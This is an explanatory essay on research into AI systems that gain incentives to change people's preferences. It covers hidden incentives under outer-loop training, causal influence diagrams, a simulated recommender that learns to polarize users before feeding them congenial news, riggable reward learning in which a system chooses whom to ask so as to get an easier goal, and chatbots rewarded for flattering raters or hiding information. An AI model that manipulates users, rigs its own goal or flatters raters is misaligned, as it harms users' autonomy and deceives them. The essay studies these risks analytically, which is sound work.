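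Krueger and colleagues think it is often better for a system to have no incentive to change people's preferences than to have an incentive to keep them as they are. Their reason is that people also change their preferences for good reasons, such as hearing a convincing argument, and a system shouldn't try to prevent that.

### A wrong guess that pays

Krueger and colleagues devised a test to find out which training methods reveal such incentives to a system. The test is simple enough that any system should pursue the incentive if training reveals it. In each round, the system predicts two random numbers, each averaging zero, and its error is the squared distance between its guess and the result. The best guess in any single round is zero for both. But if the system guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number in the next round will be exactly zero, which makes it easy to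 predict.

Suppose the first number normally has a variance of 1, as the second does. A system that always guesses zero for both has an average error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. One that always guesses just over 0.5 for the second number has an average error of about 1 + 0.5² = 1.25 on that number, and none on the first once the trick has taken effect. It makes slightly worse guesses about the second number in order to make the first predictable, much as a feed might show a few chess clips that get ignored.

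As expected, systems trained in the ordinary way almost never used this trick. After each round, ordinary training adjusts each guess to reduce the error just made, which pushes the second guess back toward zero. The trick's benefit is a smaller error on the other number a round later, which the adjustment doesn't take into account.

Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop, a second training process that supervises the first. They used population-based training, which trains many copies of a system at once and regularly compares their scores. It replaces the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent and randomly changes settings such as how fast each copy learns. Each copy still learned only from its present error, but a copy whose second guess had drifted above 0.5 tended to score better in the comparisons, so the outer loop was more likely to duplicate it. With large populations,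 the systems often failed the test, although the measure of performance had not changed.

A second test uses a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which a system plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Whatever the previous move, defecting adds 1/2 to the present reward and takes 1 from the next round's. The average reward per round is 0 for a system that always cooperates and −1/2 for one that always defects. Krueger and colleagues set their systems to count only the present reward, so the intended behavior was to defect. Without an outer loop, the systems nearly always defected. When population-based training served as the outer loop, they often cooperated, in some cases even when it compared the copies after every round.

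This last result is surprising because an outer loop that evaluates one round at a time doesn't optimize over a longer period than the system it supervises. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the loop picks up a correlation. A system that tends to repeat its moves mostly gets −1/2 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating, so cooperating can appear at least as good as defecting. To test this, they tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates how much reward each action brings, without an outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, it learned to cooperate most of the time. This required specially chosen starting conditions, and without them it always learned to defect. Still, the result shows that setting a system to ignore the future doesn't guarantee that it will behave as if it does.

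Russell says in an endnote that a simple supervised learning algorithm, which just learns to predict clicks from past examples, may not change its users' preferences unless a company runs A/B tests on it. In an A/B test, a company tries two versions of its product on different groups of users and keeps the one with better results. If the test runs for months, it can favor a version that has made its users easier to please, even if neither version was trained to look beyond the next click. The company's choice between versions then works like the outer loop.

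Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. They specified that putting an article at the top makes the user more interested in that type of article, and that the more the article interests a user, the more often users of that type come back. Users therefore change under any recommender, so the experiment could only show whether an outer loop made them change more.

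Over 20 trials, the systems with an outer loop became accurate sooner, and their users' interests changed faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, and after a few hundred steps usually only one type was left. At accuracies above 60 percent, systems with an outer loop caused more change than equally accurate systems without one, but below 60 percent they caused less. The results held as long as the users were evenly mixed at the start and the mix changed faster than individual interests did. This is evidence that an outer loop can strengthen an effect already built into the model, which includes a large supply of easily changed users.

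### Tracing the path from recommendation to reward

These tests find incentives by running a system and watching what it learns. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for checking a design before anyone builds it. The method uses a causal influence diagram, which has a node for every variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, with no loops. Decision nodes stand for what the system chooses, utility nodes for what it is trained to maximize, and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision shows what information the system has when it decides.

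For a feed trained on clicks, the diagram has these arrows:

- The user's original opinions → the system's model of those opinions → the choice of posts.
- The choice of posts → the user's later opinions.
- The user's original opinions → the user's later opinions.
- The choice of posts → clicks.
- The user's later opinions → clicks.

In the feed, the choice of posts is the decision and clicks are the utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if and only if some path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. One such path runs from the choice of posts through the user's later opinions to clicks, so the system may have an incentive to influence those opinions. No path runs from the choice of posts to the user's original opinions, so the system has no such incentive to influence them, even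 though some original opinions would lead to more clicks than others.

The exact definition compares the number of clicks the system expects from the posts it shows with the number those same posts would get if some other posts had shaped the user's opinions. If the two numbers differ under every best policy, there is a control incentive on the user's opinions. Suppose the best policy shows political posts, and users who have been reading politics click on 80 percent of them. If these users would click on only 50 percent of the same posts had cooking posts shaped their opinions instead, then changing opinions accounts for 30 percentage points, and the incentive exists. If they would still click on 80 percent, it doesn't, although the arrows are the same.

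A path therefore shows only that an incentive is possible, but without a path there is no incentive, whatever the numbers are. The definition also excludes side effects. If a feed kept people up late but their tiredness didn't affect clicks, the feed would have no incentive to make them tired, even if every best policy did so.

Everitt and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The diagram doesn't show how strong an incentive is or which of two incentives is stronger. Drawing it also requires knowing which variables affect which, although many of the arrows follow directly from how the designers built the system. In Krueger's terms, the criterion identifies whether an incentive could be present, but whether it is revealed depends on the training method, which isn't in the diagram.

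### User tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, apply this analysis to a feed that makes many recommendations in a row. The systems they study use reinforcement learning, which trains a policy to maximize total reward over time. Such a system typically works from a record of the user's recent clicks, so a natural diagram would show each recommendation changing the record and the record determining the reward.

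Kasirzadeh and Evans think this diagram leaves out the opinions and interests that a user's record doesn't capture. They imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics. The diagram therefore needs another variable for opinions and interests. What people read can change these, so arrows run from earlier recommendations to this variable and from it to later clicks. This gives a path from a recommendation through the user's later opinions to a later reward. The path takes at least two steps, so it doesn't affect the score of a myopic system.

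Everitt's criterion covers only diagrams with one decision, but we can treat the choice of a whole policy as a single decision. Kasirzadeh and Evans define two forms of what they call user tampering. User tampering is learnable if the system can affect the user's hidden opinions and would gain expected reward by doing so. A system exploits it if, in some situation, its policy makes a different recommendation from the one the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on later preferences.

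Tampering is learnable, roughly, when the incentive for it is present, and exploited when a system pursues that incentive. The definition of exploitation is broader than the word "tampering" suggests. Suppose a music service learns to play a song less often because overplaying it would permanently put the listener off it. Most listeners would be grateful, but the service is exploiting user tampering by this definition, because it would have played the song more if listeners' tastes were fixed.

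Kasirzadeh and Evans also built a simulation, in which a system makes 30 recommendations to each user and chooses each time between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing source. It gets a reward of 1 for each click. There are five types of user, with these initial chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
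| Moderate left | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| Centrist | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Moderate right | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.3 |
| Strong right | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Each time the system shows a left-wing user a right-wing article, the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1. Showing a right-wing user a left-wing article has the same effect on their chance of clicking on right-wing articles. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this loosely on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can make people more polarized. They say the chance of a click is capped at 0.75, but the formula in their appendix lets the chance reach 1.

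Here, the system can get more clicks by polarizing people. Suppose the factor is always 1.2 and the cap is 0.75. If the system shows a strong left user 30 left-wing articles, it can expect 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks. If it starts with four right-wing articles, it can expect only 0.4 clicks from them, but they raise the user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the cap. It can then expect 26 × 0.75 = 19.5 clicks from 26 left-wing articles, for a total of 19.9.

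Kasirzadeh and Evans trained a system with Q-learning, which in a problem this small will converge on the best policy given enough training. They then tested the policy over 10,000 episodes with each type of user. With left-wing users, the system spent roughly the first quarter of the episode finding out what they liked, mainly by showing left-wing and centrist articles. In the second quarter, it showed them mostly right-wing articles, despite getting few clicks. In the second half, it showed them mostly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrists mainly centrist articles, which makes sense because the programmers had made centrists immune to polarization. The same three phases appeared with types of user that were not in its training, such as one with a 0.5 chance of clicking on left-wing articles and 0.05 on anything else.

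A much simpler policy, which recommended at random for the first third of the episode and then stuck with whichever source had done best, did about as well. Kasirzadeh and Evans think this makes their result more worrying, since training kept arriving at the manipulative policy when a harmless one would have done nearly as well. But the simpler policy wasn't harmless, because ten random recommendations include about three from the opposing side, and with a factor of 1.2, three raise a strong left user's chance of clicking from 0.4 to about 0.69. So we can't tell from this comparison how well a system could do if it left its users' opinions alone.

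### Whether changed users are worth more

In this simulation, the system polarizes people because polarized users click more. *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr 2022), a master's thesis inspired by an earlier version of Kasirzadeh and Evans's work, describes a simulation in which polarized users don't click more. Users' opinions lie on a scale from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right). Articles close to a user's opinion pull it toward them, while articles far from it push it away. The chance of a click depends mainly on how closely the article matches the user's opinion, and users who see too many articles they don't care for may leave.

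Sparr trained three systems with a deep-learning version of Q-learning and tested each on the same 1,000 users. The system rewarded for any click changed users' opinions only a little on average. Users gathered around −0.5 and 0.25, close to the population's original peaks, and fewer held extreme views. The system rewarded only for clicks on far-left and far-right articles moved users to about −0.8 or 0.8, but it lost nearly half of those who started in the center. The system rewarded only for clicks on moderate articles moved most users to within about 0.25 of the center.

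Sparr's result differs from Kasirzadeh and Evans's because, in Sparr's model, a moderate who sees moderate articles clicks about as often as an extremist who sees extreme ones. A system rewarded for every click therefore gains little by turning one into the other. How much a recommender can gain by changing its users depends on whether some preferences bring it more reward than others. Russell assumes they do when he says extremists are more predictable. Kasirzadeh and Evans build a similar assumption into their simulation, Sparr leaves it out, and none of them tests it on real people.

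All these recommender experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, are simulations in which the programmers decided how recommendations change people. They show that a learning system can discover and use such an effect where it exists, but they can't show whether it exists outside the simulation or how large it is. Lankireddy's 2025 analysis is also theoretical, and it assumes that users drift toward what they are shown.

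Real users may also resist. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who sometimes deliberately ignore recommendations to protect their existing preferences. It cites surveys in which users report choosing what to watch or read partly with the algorithm in mind. It also cites the psychological idea that people tend to return to a baseline opinion after a temporary change. If such behavior is common, simulations with passive users will overstate how much a system can gain by changing users' preferences.

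### Rigging the goal

A feed can change how often its users click by changing their opinions, but its goal is still to get clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore distinguish user tampering from reward tampering, in which a system interferes with how its results are scored. A system that has to learn its goal from people is different, because influencing those people can change the goal itself.

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, study systems that learn their goal while already pursuing it. Their example is a child who will become a banker or a doctor and settles the question by asking one parent. Whatever that parent answers becomes the child's goal. Banking is easier to succeed at, so a child with that goal gets a reward of 10, and a child with the goal of being a doctor gets 1. What kind of learning this is depends on what the parents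 would say:

| What the parents would say | Effect of choosing whom to ask | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on what | None | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | It can change the answer, but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | It decides the answer | Riggable |

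Learning is uninfluenceable if the right goal depends only on facts about the world that the system can discover but not change. Formally, let *h* be everything the system has done and observed, and let *w* range over the ways the world might be. The probability the system gives to a goal *R* must satisfy P(*R* | *h*) = Σ P(*R* | *w*) P(*w* | *h*), where the sum is over every *w*. The system's actions can affect how much it learns about *w*, but P(*R* | *w*) is fixed in advance.

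Being unriggable is a weaker condition. It requires only that the system's expected goal, averaged over the possible answers, is the same whatever policy it follows. Armstrong and colleagues use a game of chess to show why this isn't enough. A coin toss decides whether the system plays white or black, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, it can choose to swap the goals, so that it wants the other side to win. Its goal is still equally likely to be a win for white or a win for black. But the system gains by swapping, because it is much easier to lose at chess on purpose than to win.

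In the riggable case, a system may do something that is worse by every goal it could have. Suppose asking the mother costs 1 point, whichever career the child ends up wanting:

| Goal used for scoring | Ask the mother, become set on banking | Ask the father, become set on medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Banker | 9 | 10 |
| Doctor | 0 | 1 |
| Whichever goal the child ends up with | 9 | 1 |

Asking the father is better by either fixed goal, but a system built to maximize success at whatever goal it ends up with will ask the mother. Ana's Moon pill likewise improved her life only when each life was scored by the desires she had in it, as on the proactive view. A system that scores outcomes this way will accept a loss to have its goal replaced by an easier one.

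Armstrong and colleagues ran a version of the example on a small grid, where each step subtracts 0.1 from the score and the system has to walk to a parent to ask. They compared this system with one whose goal was fixed as whatever the mother would say if asked. When the mother was certain to say banker and the father doctor, the system with the fixed goal went straight to the money and scored 9.9. The other system made a pointless trip to the mother first and scored 9.5, because banking could become its goal only once it heard her answer.

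When both parents were certain to say doctor, the system that could rig its goal avoided asking them. Until it asked, it treated each career as equally likely to be the right one, so it valued going for the money at half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step, or 4.9. Judged by what the parents wanted, it scored −0.1. The system with the fixed goal went to the doctor's stethoscope and scored 0.9.

Nobody's preferences change in these experiments, because the parents' answers are fixed from the start and the system only chooses which of them to get. A system that learns from people's feedback could also change the answers. Krueger and colleagues point out that any system trained on human feedback might improve its results by making people's preferences easier to satisfy. Armstrong and colleagues think that if people can modify a system's goal while it is running, its learning will almost certainly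 be riggable. To avoid this, its designers would have to decide much more in advance about whose answers count and under what conditions.

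## Which of a person's changing preferences a system should serve

A system that learns from only one person can still get conflicting answers, because people change their minds. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, published by Micah Carroll and colleagues in 2024, gives the example of Alice, who has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food. Obeying the second request would respect her current wishes. But suppose the developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice would end up content with her diet, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

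### Preferences as part of what the system can change

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a Markov decision process. This is a model with a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a rule that gives a reward for each step. The reward rule never changes. The dynamic-reward model of Carroll and colleagues adds the person's preferences, written θ, which include beliefs and moods so far as these affect how the person rates what the system does. Two parts of the model then change:

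- *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) is the probability that action *a*, taken in state *s* with a person whose preferences are θ, leads to state *s′* and preferences θ′.
- *R*(θ; *s*, *a*, *s′*) is the score that a person with preferences θ gives to that step.

Every step therefore has a score for each set of preferences the person might have, including those they don't have at the time. For example, a sober man can say what his friends should do when he is drunk, even if he will want something else then.

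Carroll and colleagues argue that treating θ as one more fact about the world, under a single reward rule, does not avoid the choice between a person's changing preferences. Either the rule scores each step by the preferences the person has at that step, which is only one option among several, or it leaves open which preferences to score by. They prove that for any given way of scoring every possible history, an ordinary model with a fixed reward gives the same best policies, but the proof assumes that the scoring has already been chosen.

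A policy is best by preferences θ if it maximizes the expected total of *R*(θ; *s*, *a*, *s′*) over all steps up to the horizon *H*, with θ held fixed even if the person's preferences change. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by every θ the person could come to have. If there is such a policy, the system can follow it without having to choose which θ to use.

The definition of influence uses a baseline policy π₀, under which the system never does anything. Let P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) be the probability that the person's preferences follow the course θ₀, θ₁, … under a policy π. An objective creates an influence incentive if P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π\*) differs from P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π₀) for every policy π\* that is best for that objective. This definition is broader than that of Everitt and colleagues' control incentives, because it includes preference changes that are only side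 effects of achieving a high score.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his natural state. The scores are as follows:

| Bob's preferences | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

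Natural Bob gives the second action −100 even for times when he would already be a conspiracy theorist and would enjoy it.

Suppose each step gets its score from whichever Bob exists when the system acts. The first showing scores −100, because natural Bob rates it, and each later one scores 100. Over *H* steps, constant influence totals −100 + 100(*H* − 1), while doing nothing totals 10*H*. With two steps, influence loses by 0 to 20. With three it wins by 100 to 30, and its lead grows from there. The three-step totals show how much depends on the judge:

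| Who scores all three steps | Never show them | Always show them |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 30 | −300 |
| Conspiracy-theorist Bob | −300 | 300 |
| Whichever Bob exists at each step | 30 | 100 |

The two Bobs have no best policy in common, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Most readers will side with natural Bob, but Carroll and colleagues give a second example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. When she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100, but when she is energized, she rates it at 100 and wants the nudges even for times when she will be tired and won't want them. Many people who would leave Bob alone would nudge Diana. Since the two models are identical, no rule based only on states, actions and scores can recommend both leaving Bob alone and nudging Diana.

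One could object that the numbers omit relevant facts, such as that the conspiracy theories are false. Carroll and colleagues agree that the description is incomplete, but doubt that designers could ever get everything relevant into people's ratings. If Bob's case does differ from Diana's, the difference must lie in something like the legitimacy of the change, which the model doesn't represent.

Someone might also say that if natural Bob really objected to spending years as a conspiracy theorist, he would score the first step far enough below −100 to outweigh those years. But the other Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

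### The effect of the horizon

In Bob's case, influence leads to a higher score only from the third step onward. Theorem 1 in the paper generalizes this. It assumes a finite model in which nothing happens by chance and the person has two possible sets of preferences. The person starts with the first set, and the system can reach a state where a particular action switches them to the second set for good. Each step is scored by the preferences the person has at that step. If some policy has a higher long-run average score per step after the switch than any policy can achieve without it, then every best policy makes the switch when the horizon is long enough.

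This is because the loss from switching is fixed, while the gain grows with the number of steps. If changing someone loses 500 points once and adds 1 point to every later step, the gains make up the loss after about 500 steps. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because doing nothing changes him back. If the change were permanent, the averages would be 100 and 10 and the theorem would apply. The theorem doesn't imply that the switch is bad. A child who learns to read, and from then on rates her afternoons more highly, can also meet its conditions.

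Keeping a system's planning horizon short is not enough to stop it from changing people's preferences. Suppose a reader who trusts a feed rates ordinary news at 5 and a clickbait story at 8. One clickbait story disillusions her permanently, and she then rates news at 1 and clickbait at 0. A system that considers only the next step shows her clickbait because 8 is more than 5, and so changes her preferences. Over 100 steps, starting with clickbait and then showing news earns 8 + 99 = 107 points, while showing only news earns 500. A longer horizon therefore removes the incentive to mislead her at the start, but the best plan for exactly 100 steps still ends with a clickbait story, because there are no later ratings for it to lower. A system that plans afresh before each step, always looking several steps ahead, never reaches that last step, so it keeps showing her news.

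Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait. They warn that the same change could reward other kinds of influence, such as encouraging addictive habits that take many sessions to form. A longer horizon gives a system time to use slower kinds of influence and make up the points they lose at first, but it also includes their delayed harms in the score. In one of their constructed examples, which shows both effects, influence loses 10 points in each of the first two steps and then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on, while leaving the person alone earns 1 point every step. Influence scores lower over five steps, by 4 to 5, but higher over six, by 10 to 6. It still scores higher over fifteen steps, by 19 to 15, and scores lower again from sixteen onward. Nobody could find the safe horizons in such a case without already knowing how the influence works.

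It can also be hard to tell what a system's horizon is. In 2016 YouTube chose each video by the predicted length of the user's whole session. That length depends on later videos too, although the system looks myopic because it picks one video at a time and doesn't plan the next. If a company repeatedly retrains such a predictor on the sessions its latest version produced, and the predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the policy that full long-term planning would have found. This may happen only in part, because real predictions contain errors and real audiences change.

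### Eight objectives

No horizon is safe in general, so Carroll and colleagues examine the objective itself, comparing eight ways of deciding whose ratings count. Besides the case of Bob, they use one adapted from Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy, but he does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him, but if it did, he would find himself averse to the poet's life.

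The table gives the best policy for each man under each objective, assuming that Bob starts in his natural state and that the horizon is at least three steps. "Influence" means showing Bob conspiracy theories or pushing Derek into poetry.

| Objective | Whose ratings count | Bob | Derek | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | At each step, the person as they are then | Influence | Do nothing | Often makes it pay to change people |
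| Final | At every step, the person as they are at the end | Influence | Influence until the last step | Earlier objections count for nothing |
| Initial | At every step, the person as they were at the start | Do nothing | Influence | Can lock people in, or lead them away from the preferences it serves |
| Natural-shift | At each step, the person as they would have been without the system | Do nothing | Influence | Gives up on improving on that course, and can still change people |
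| Constrained real-time | As real-time, but only for policies that leave preferences on their baseline | Do nothing | Do nothing | Rules out helpful changes and often any action |
| Myopic | For the next step only, the person as they are now | Do nothing | Influence | Can reward clickbait, and makes systems less capable |
| Privileged | One set of preferences that the designer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection | Somebody has to make the selection |
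| Unanimous (ParetoUD) | Everyone the person could become | Do nothing | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

The real-time objective leads to the wrong policy for Bob and a reasonable one for Derek, and the reverse is true of the initial objective. Two other objectives leave both men alone, but that is because they allow the system to do very little.

The final objective has an odd result in Derek's case. The best policy under this objective pushes him to write poetry until the last step and then lets him stop. By the end he longs to be a poet again, and he approves of all the time he spent as one, though he was averse to it while it lasted. In Bob's case, the final objective favors influence even when there is only one step, because a single showing makes him approve of it.

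Existing systems roughly fit several of these rows, although each match depends on simplifying assumptions. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning on clicks comes close to the real-time objective, because users click on what they want at that moment. Developers often train chatbots to produce the kind of reply that people prefer when comparing several. The raters judge each reply after reading it, which resembles the final objective. Flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information can therefore raise a reply's rating. This training also resembles the myopic objective, because it usually scores single replies rather than whole conversations.

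### Lock-in and the reluctant poet

Serving a person's initial preferences fails as an objective in two opposite ways. It looks safe because, if later preferences never count, a system seems to have nothing to gain by changing them.

The first failure is lock-in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences. By those preferences, the best policy is to show him conspiracy theories at every step. If he drifts back to his natural state, the system keeps showing him conspiracy theories until he believes in them again, although in his natural state he rates each showing at −100. Relearning his preferences at intervals may not help, because he will ask for more conspiracy theories if he is still a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar risk with a therapy chatbot. If the chatbot learns a client's preferences while he still endorses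 unhealthy ways of thinking, it may keep encouraging those ways of thinking when he would otherwise have begun to question them.

In these cases the system preserves a person's preferences by supplying what they asked for. It can also preserve them by obstructing the person, as in the paper's example from the cooking game Overcooked. A person and a robot make soup together. Each soup needs three onions and one plate, and the person rates a game by its score plus a small bonus for the jobs she enjoys. Doing a job makes her enjoy it more. At first she cares only about delivering plates. She could easily drop an onion in the pot as she crosses the kitchen, which would raise the score. But then she would start to enjoy handling onions and would deliver fewer plates, which is worse by her initial preferences. A robot that serves those preferences would therefore block her way to the pot. A robot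 with the real-time objective might instead block the plates until she switched to onions, because each soup gives her three chances to enjoy handling an onion and only one to enjoy delivering a plate.

Derek's case shows the second failure, in which serving a person's initial preferences destroys them. Derek at first longs to be a poet, and the best way to satisfy that desire is to make him one, which turns him into somebody who rates every step of that life at −10. The assistant keeps him writing anyway because it ignores his present ratings, and it would do the same however low they were. Derek no longer wants to be a poet, so the only reason to continue is that he once did. A paternalist might reply that he wanted to be a poet whether or not it made him happy. People do sometimes stay loyal to an ambition through years of misery, but Derek has lost his.

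Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, study lock-in across a population in which everyone has a personal assistant. At each step of their model, the assistant's estimate (*M*) of a person's values (*V*) moves a fraction λ of the way toward those values. Experience moves the person's values a fraction *w* of the way toward the values that would serve the person best in current conditions (*E*), which slowly change. The assistant's influence moves the person's values a fraction α of the way toward its estimate. Friends and random exploration also affect people's values.

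If we leave out friends and random exploration and let *E* move steadily by *v* at each step, the equations imply that the person ends up trailing behind *E* by

(*v* / *w*) × (1 + α/λ).

With *v* = 0.01 and *w* = 0.1, a person without an assistant trails by 0.1. An assistant with α = 0.2 that updates its estimate slowly, at λ = 0.05, increases the gap to 0.5. If it updates at λ = 0.2, the gap is only 0.2. An assistant with an outdated estimate of its user's values therefore widens the gap, and a more persuasive one widens it more. Tomašev and colleagues also describe trust traps. People in the model use an assistant more when its estimate agrees with their values, so a person and an assistant that have fallen behind together go on trusting each other.

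The model assumes that assistants pull people toward their own past values, so it can show the effects of such a pull but not whether the pull exists. It also assumes that conditions determine which values are best. The paper explicitly draws no ethical conclusion from this, and notes that resisting some changes in society may be morally necessary.

### When everyone a person could become has a veto

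Carroll and colleagues designed the unanimous objective to allow good influence, such as teaching or therapy, without having to define it. Let EU(θ, π) be the expected total score of policy π when preferences θ are used to score every step, and let π₀ be the policy of doing nothing. A policy is unambiguously desirable if EU(θ, π) ≥ EU(θ, π₀) for every θ the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass this test, the system picks one for which any other passing policy that scores higher under some θ scores lower under another. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposed a similar test for nudges, the small interventions by which institutions steer people's choices. He suggested that the people being nudged should judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

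The test works well when all the selves agree that the present situation is bad. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI system could persuade Taylor to do either. Taylor the cook would prefer cooking and Taylor the teacher would prefer teaching, but both of them, and the undecided Taylor, think that remaining stuck is the worst outcome, so persuasion in either direction passes the test. The test also never adds the selves' scores together, so we don't have to decide whether 10 points for one self are worth as much as 10 points for another.

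In Bob's case, it doesn't permit the system to show even one conspiracy theory, because natural Bob loses 110 points each time the system does so instead of doing nothing. This holds even if Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist and asks for the material, because he could still become natural Bob. Energized Diana likewise gets no nudges, because tired Diana would veto them.

The difficulty gets worse as systems become more capable. Every self that the system could bring about has a veto, however unlikely or undesirable that outcome is. Suppose a more persuasive system could also turn Taylor into someone who values being undecided. That Taylor would veto both careers, although nobody intends to create such a person. The more ways a system can change people, the more possible selves it has to satisfy, and the more likely it is that only inaction will satisfy them all. Excluding selves that only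 manipulation could produce would help, but designers would then have to decide what counts as manipulation, a judgment the objective was meant to avoid.

Doing nothing is not neutral either, because it leaves Diana on the couch, and a company can hardly sell an assistant that does nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no helpful action passes the test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

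### The objectives as theories of well-being

Three of the objectives closely resemble theories of what makes a life go well. Carroll and colleagues compare the initial objective to Parfit's present-aim theory, according to which people should act on the aims they have now and give no special weight to later ones. They do not draw the other two parallels, which are looser.

The real-time objective resembles the proactive view, especially Heathwood's version, on which a person must still have a desire when they get its object. The last row of Bob's three-step table scores each life by the desires in it, as the proactive view does with Ana's Moon pill. Another of the paper's examples puts more pressure on this rule. A person has two possible sets of preferences, and an action called influence puts them in the second:

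| Preferences | Do nothing | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| First set | 5 | 0 |
| Second set | 25 | 20 |

Under either set of preferences, doing nothing is always 5 points better than influencing the person, but someone with the second set rates everything higher. Over four steps, the best real-time policy therefore influences the person three times and then stops, for a total of 0 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 65, compared with 20 for doing nothing throughout. Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect what both selves agree on. A defender of the proactive view could compare the case to curing depression, after which nearly everything seems better, and say that the cure is worth an unpleasant treatment. That reply assumes that the higher ratings reflect a better life and not just a more generous use of the scale, and the model gives no way to check this.

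The initial objective corresponds to theories that count only present desires, and it has similar trouble with desires a person will acquire. The natural-shift objective is closest to Dietz's choice-relative theory, which ignores desires that depend on what the evaluator does. Suppose the system, like the hypnotist, can make Nora want *The Song of Roland*. If she would never want the book without the system, the objective assigns no value to giving her both the desire and the book. If somebody else is about to hypnotize her, the desire is part of her baseline, and the system does well to order a copy, as her brother did.

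Dietz's theory and the natural-shift approach differ once the system has acted. On Dietz's theory, the hypnotist should count Nora's desire as soon as she has it. A natural-shift system that sets its baseline only at the start never counts it. A system that recalculates the baseline before each step does count it, but will also keep showing Bob conspiracy theories once he has become a conspiracy theorist, no matter how he became one.

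Derek's case also raises the problem of frustration that the choice-relative theory faced. Without the assistant, Derek would have kept his ambition and never come to dislike poetry. The natural-shift objective therefore gives his dislike no weight, just as a hypnotist could ignore the frustration he caused if he disregarded every desire he had created.

Consider how the three objectives apply to Steven, the depressed man from Fargo with a choice of two cures. Only Drug C would make him like the cold weather there. The real-time objective ranks Drug C higher, because Steven will rate the weather after he takes the drug. The initial objective ranks the two drugs equally, because he doesn't care about the weather now. The natural-shift objective also ranks them equally, because without either drug he would never have come to care. Only the real-time objective selects the right drug for Steven,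 but it is also the one that would turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist. Ignoring the preferences a system creates would protect people like Bob but could leave people like Steven with the worse drug, and theories of well-being that ignore created preferences face the same problem.

### Real change and noise in people's answers

All of these objectives assume that designers know what a person's preferences are and how they would develop. But a system has to infer preferences from behavior, and the usual methods also count the effects of hunger, tiredness and mistakes as preferences. Carroll and colleagues mention that such a method may infer that a weak chess player is trying to lose. An apparent change in someone's preferences may therefore only be a change in how hungry or tired they are, or in the mistakes they make.

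*Moral Change or Noise?*, a 2025 study by Vijay Keswani and colleagues, measured how much people's moral choices vary over a short period. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight respects, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how much they used to drink and whether they had committed violent crimes. Each session had 60 choices, and participants took part in up to five sessions over as much as two weeks. Six of the choices came up twice in every session, with the order of the details and the position of the patients shuffled.

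The 404 people who completed at least three sessions changed their answers to the same question about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. They were most consistent when seven of the eight details favored the same patient, and less so when the details were more evenly balanced. The researchers also fitted a simple statistical model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less the models agreed, though the correlation was weak (−0.12).

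Keswani and colleagues argue that this is not just random noise, because people changed their answers more when they found a choice difficult, took more details into account or thought for longer. The point about difficulty is weaker than it looks, because noise alone would also produce more reversals on close questions. If somebody only slightly prefers one patient, a small random disturbance is enough to reverse the choice.

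Their evidence about prediction is more informative. They trained models to predict each person's choices, and the error rate was about 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. Some difference is inevitable, since nobody can predict random variation in answers. But for the least stable group, errors also became more frequent the more questions had passed since training. This increase was clear for models trained on three of the four sessions. Constant random variation would not make errors increase over time, so the increase suggests that something in how these people chose was shifting, although they may also have become more careless.

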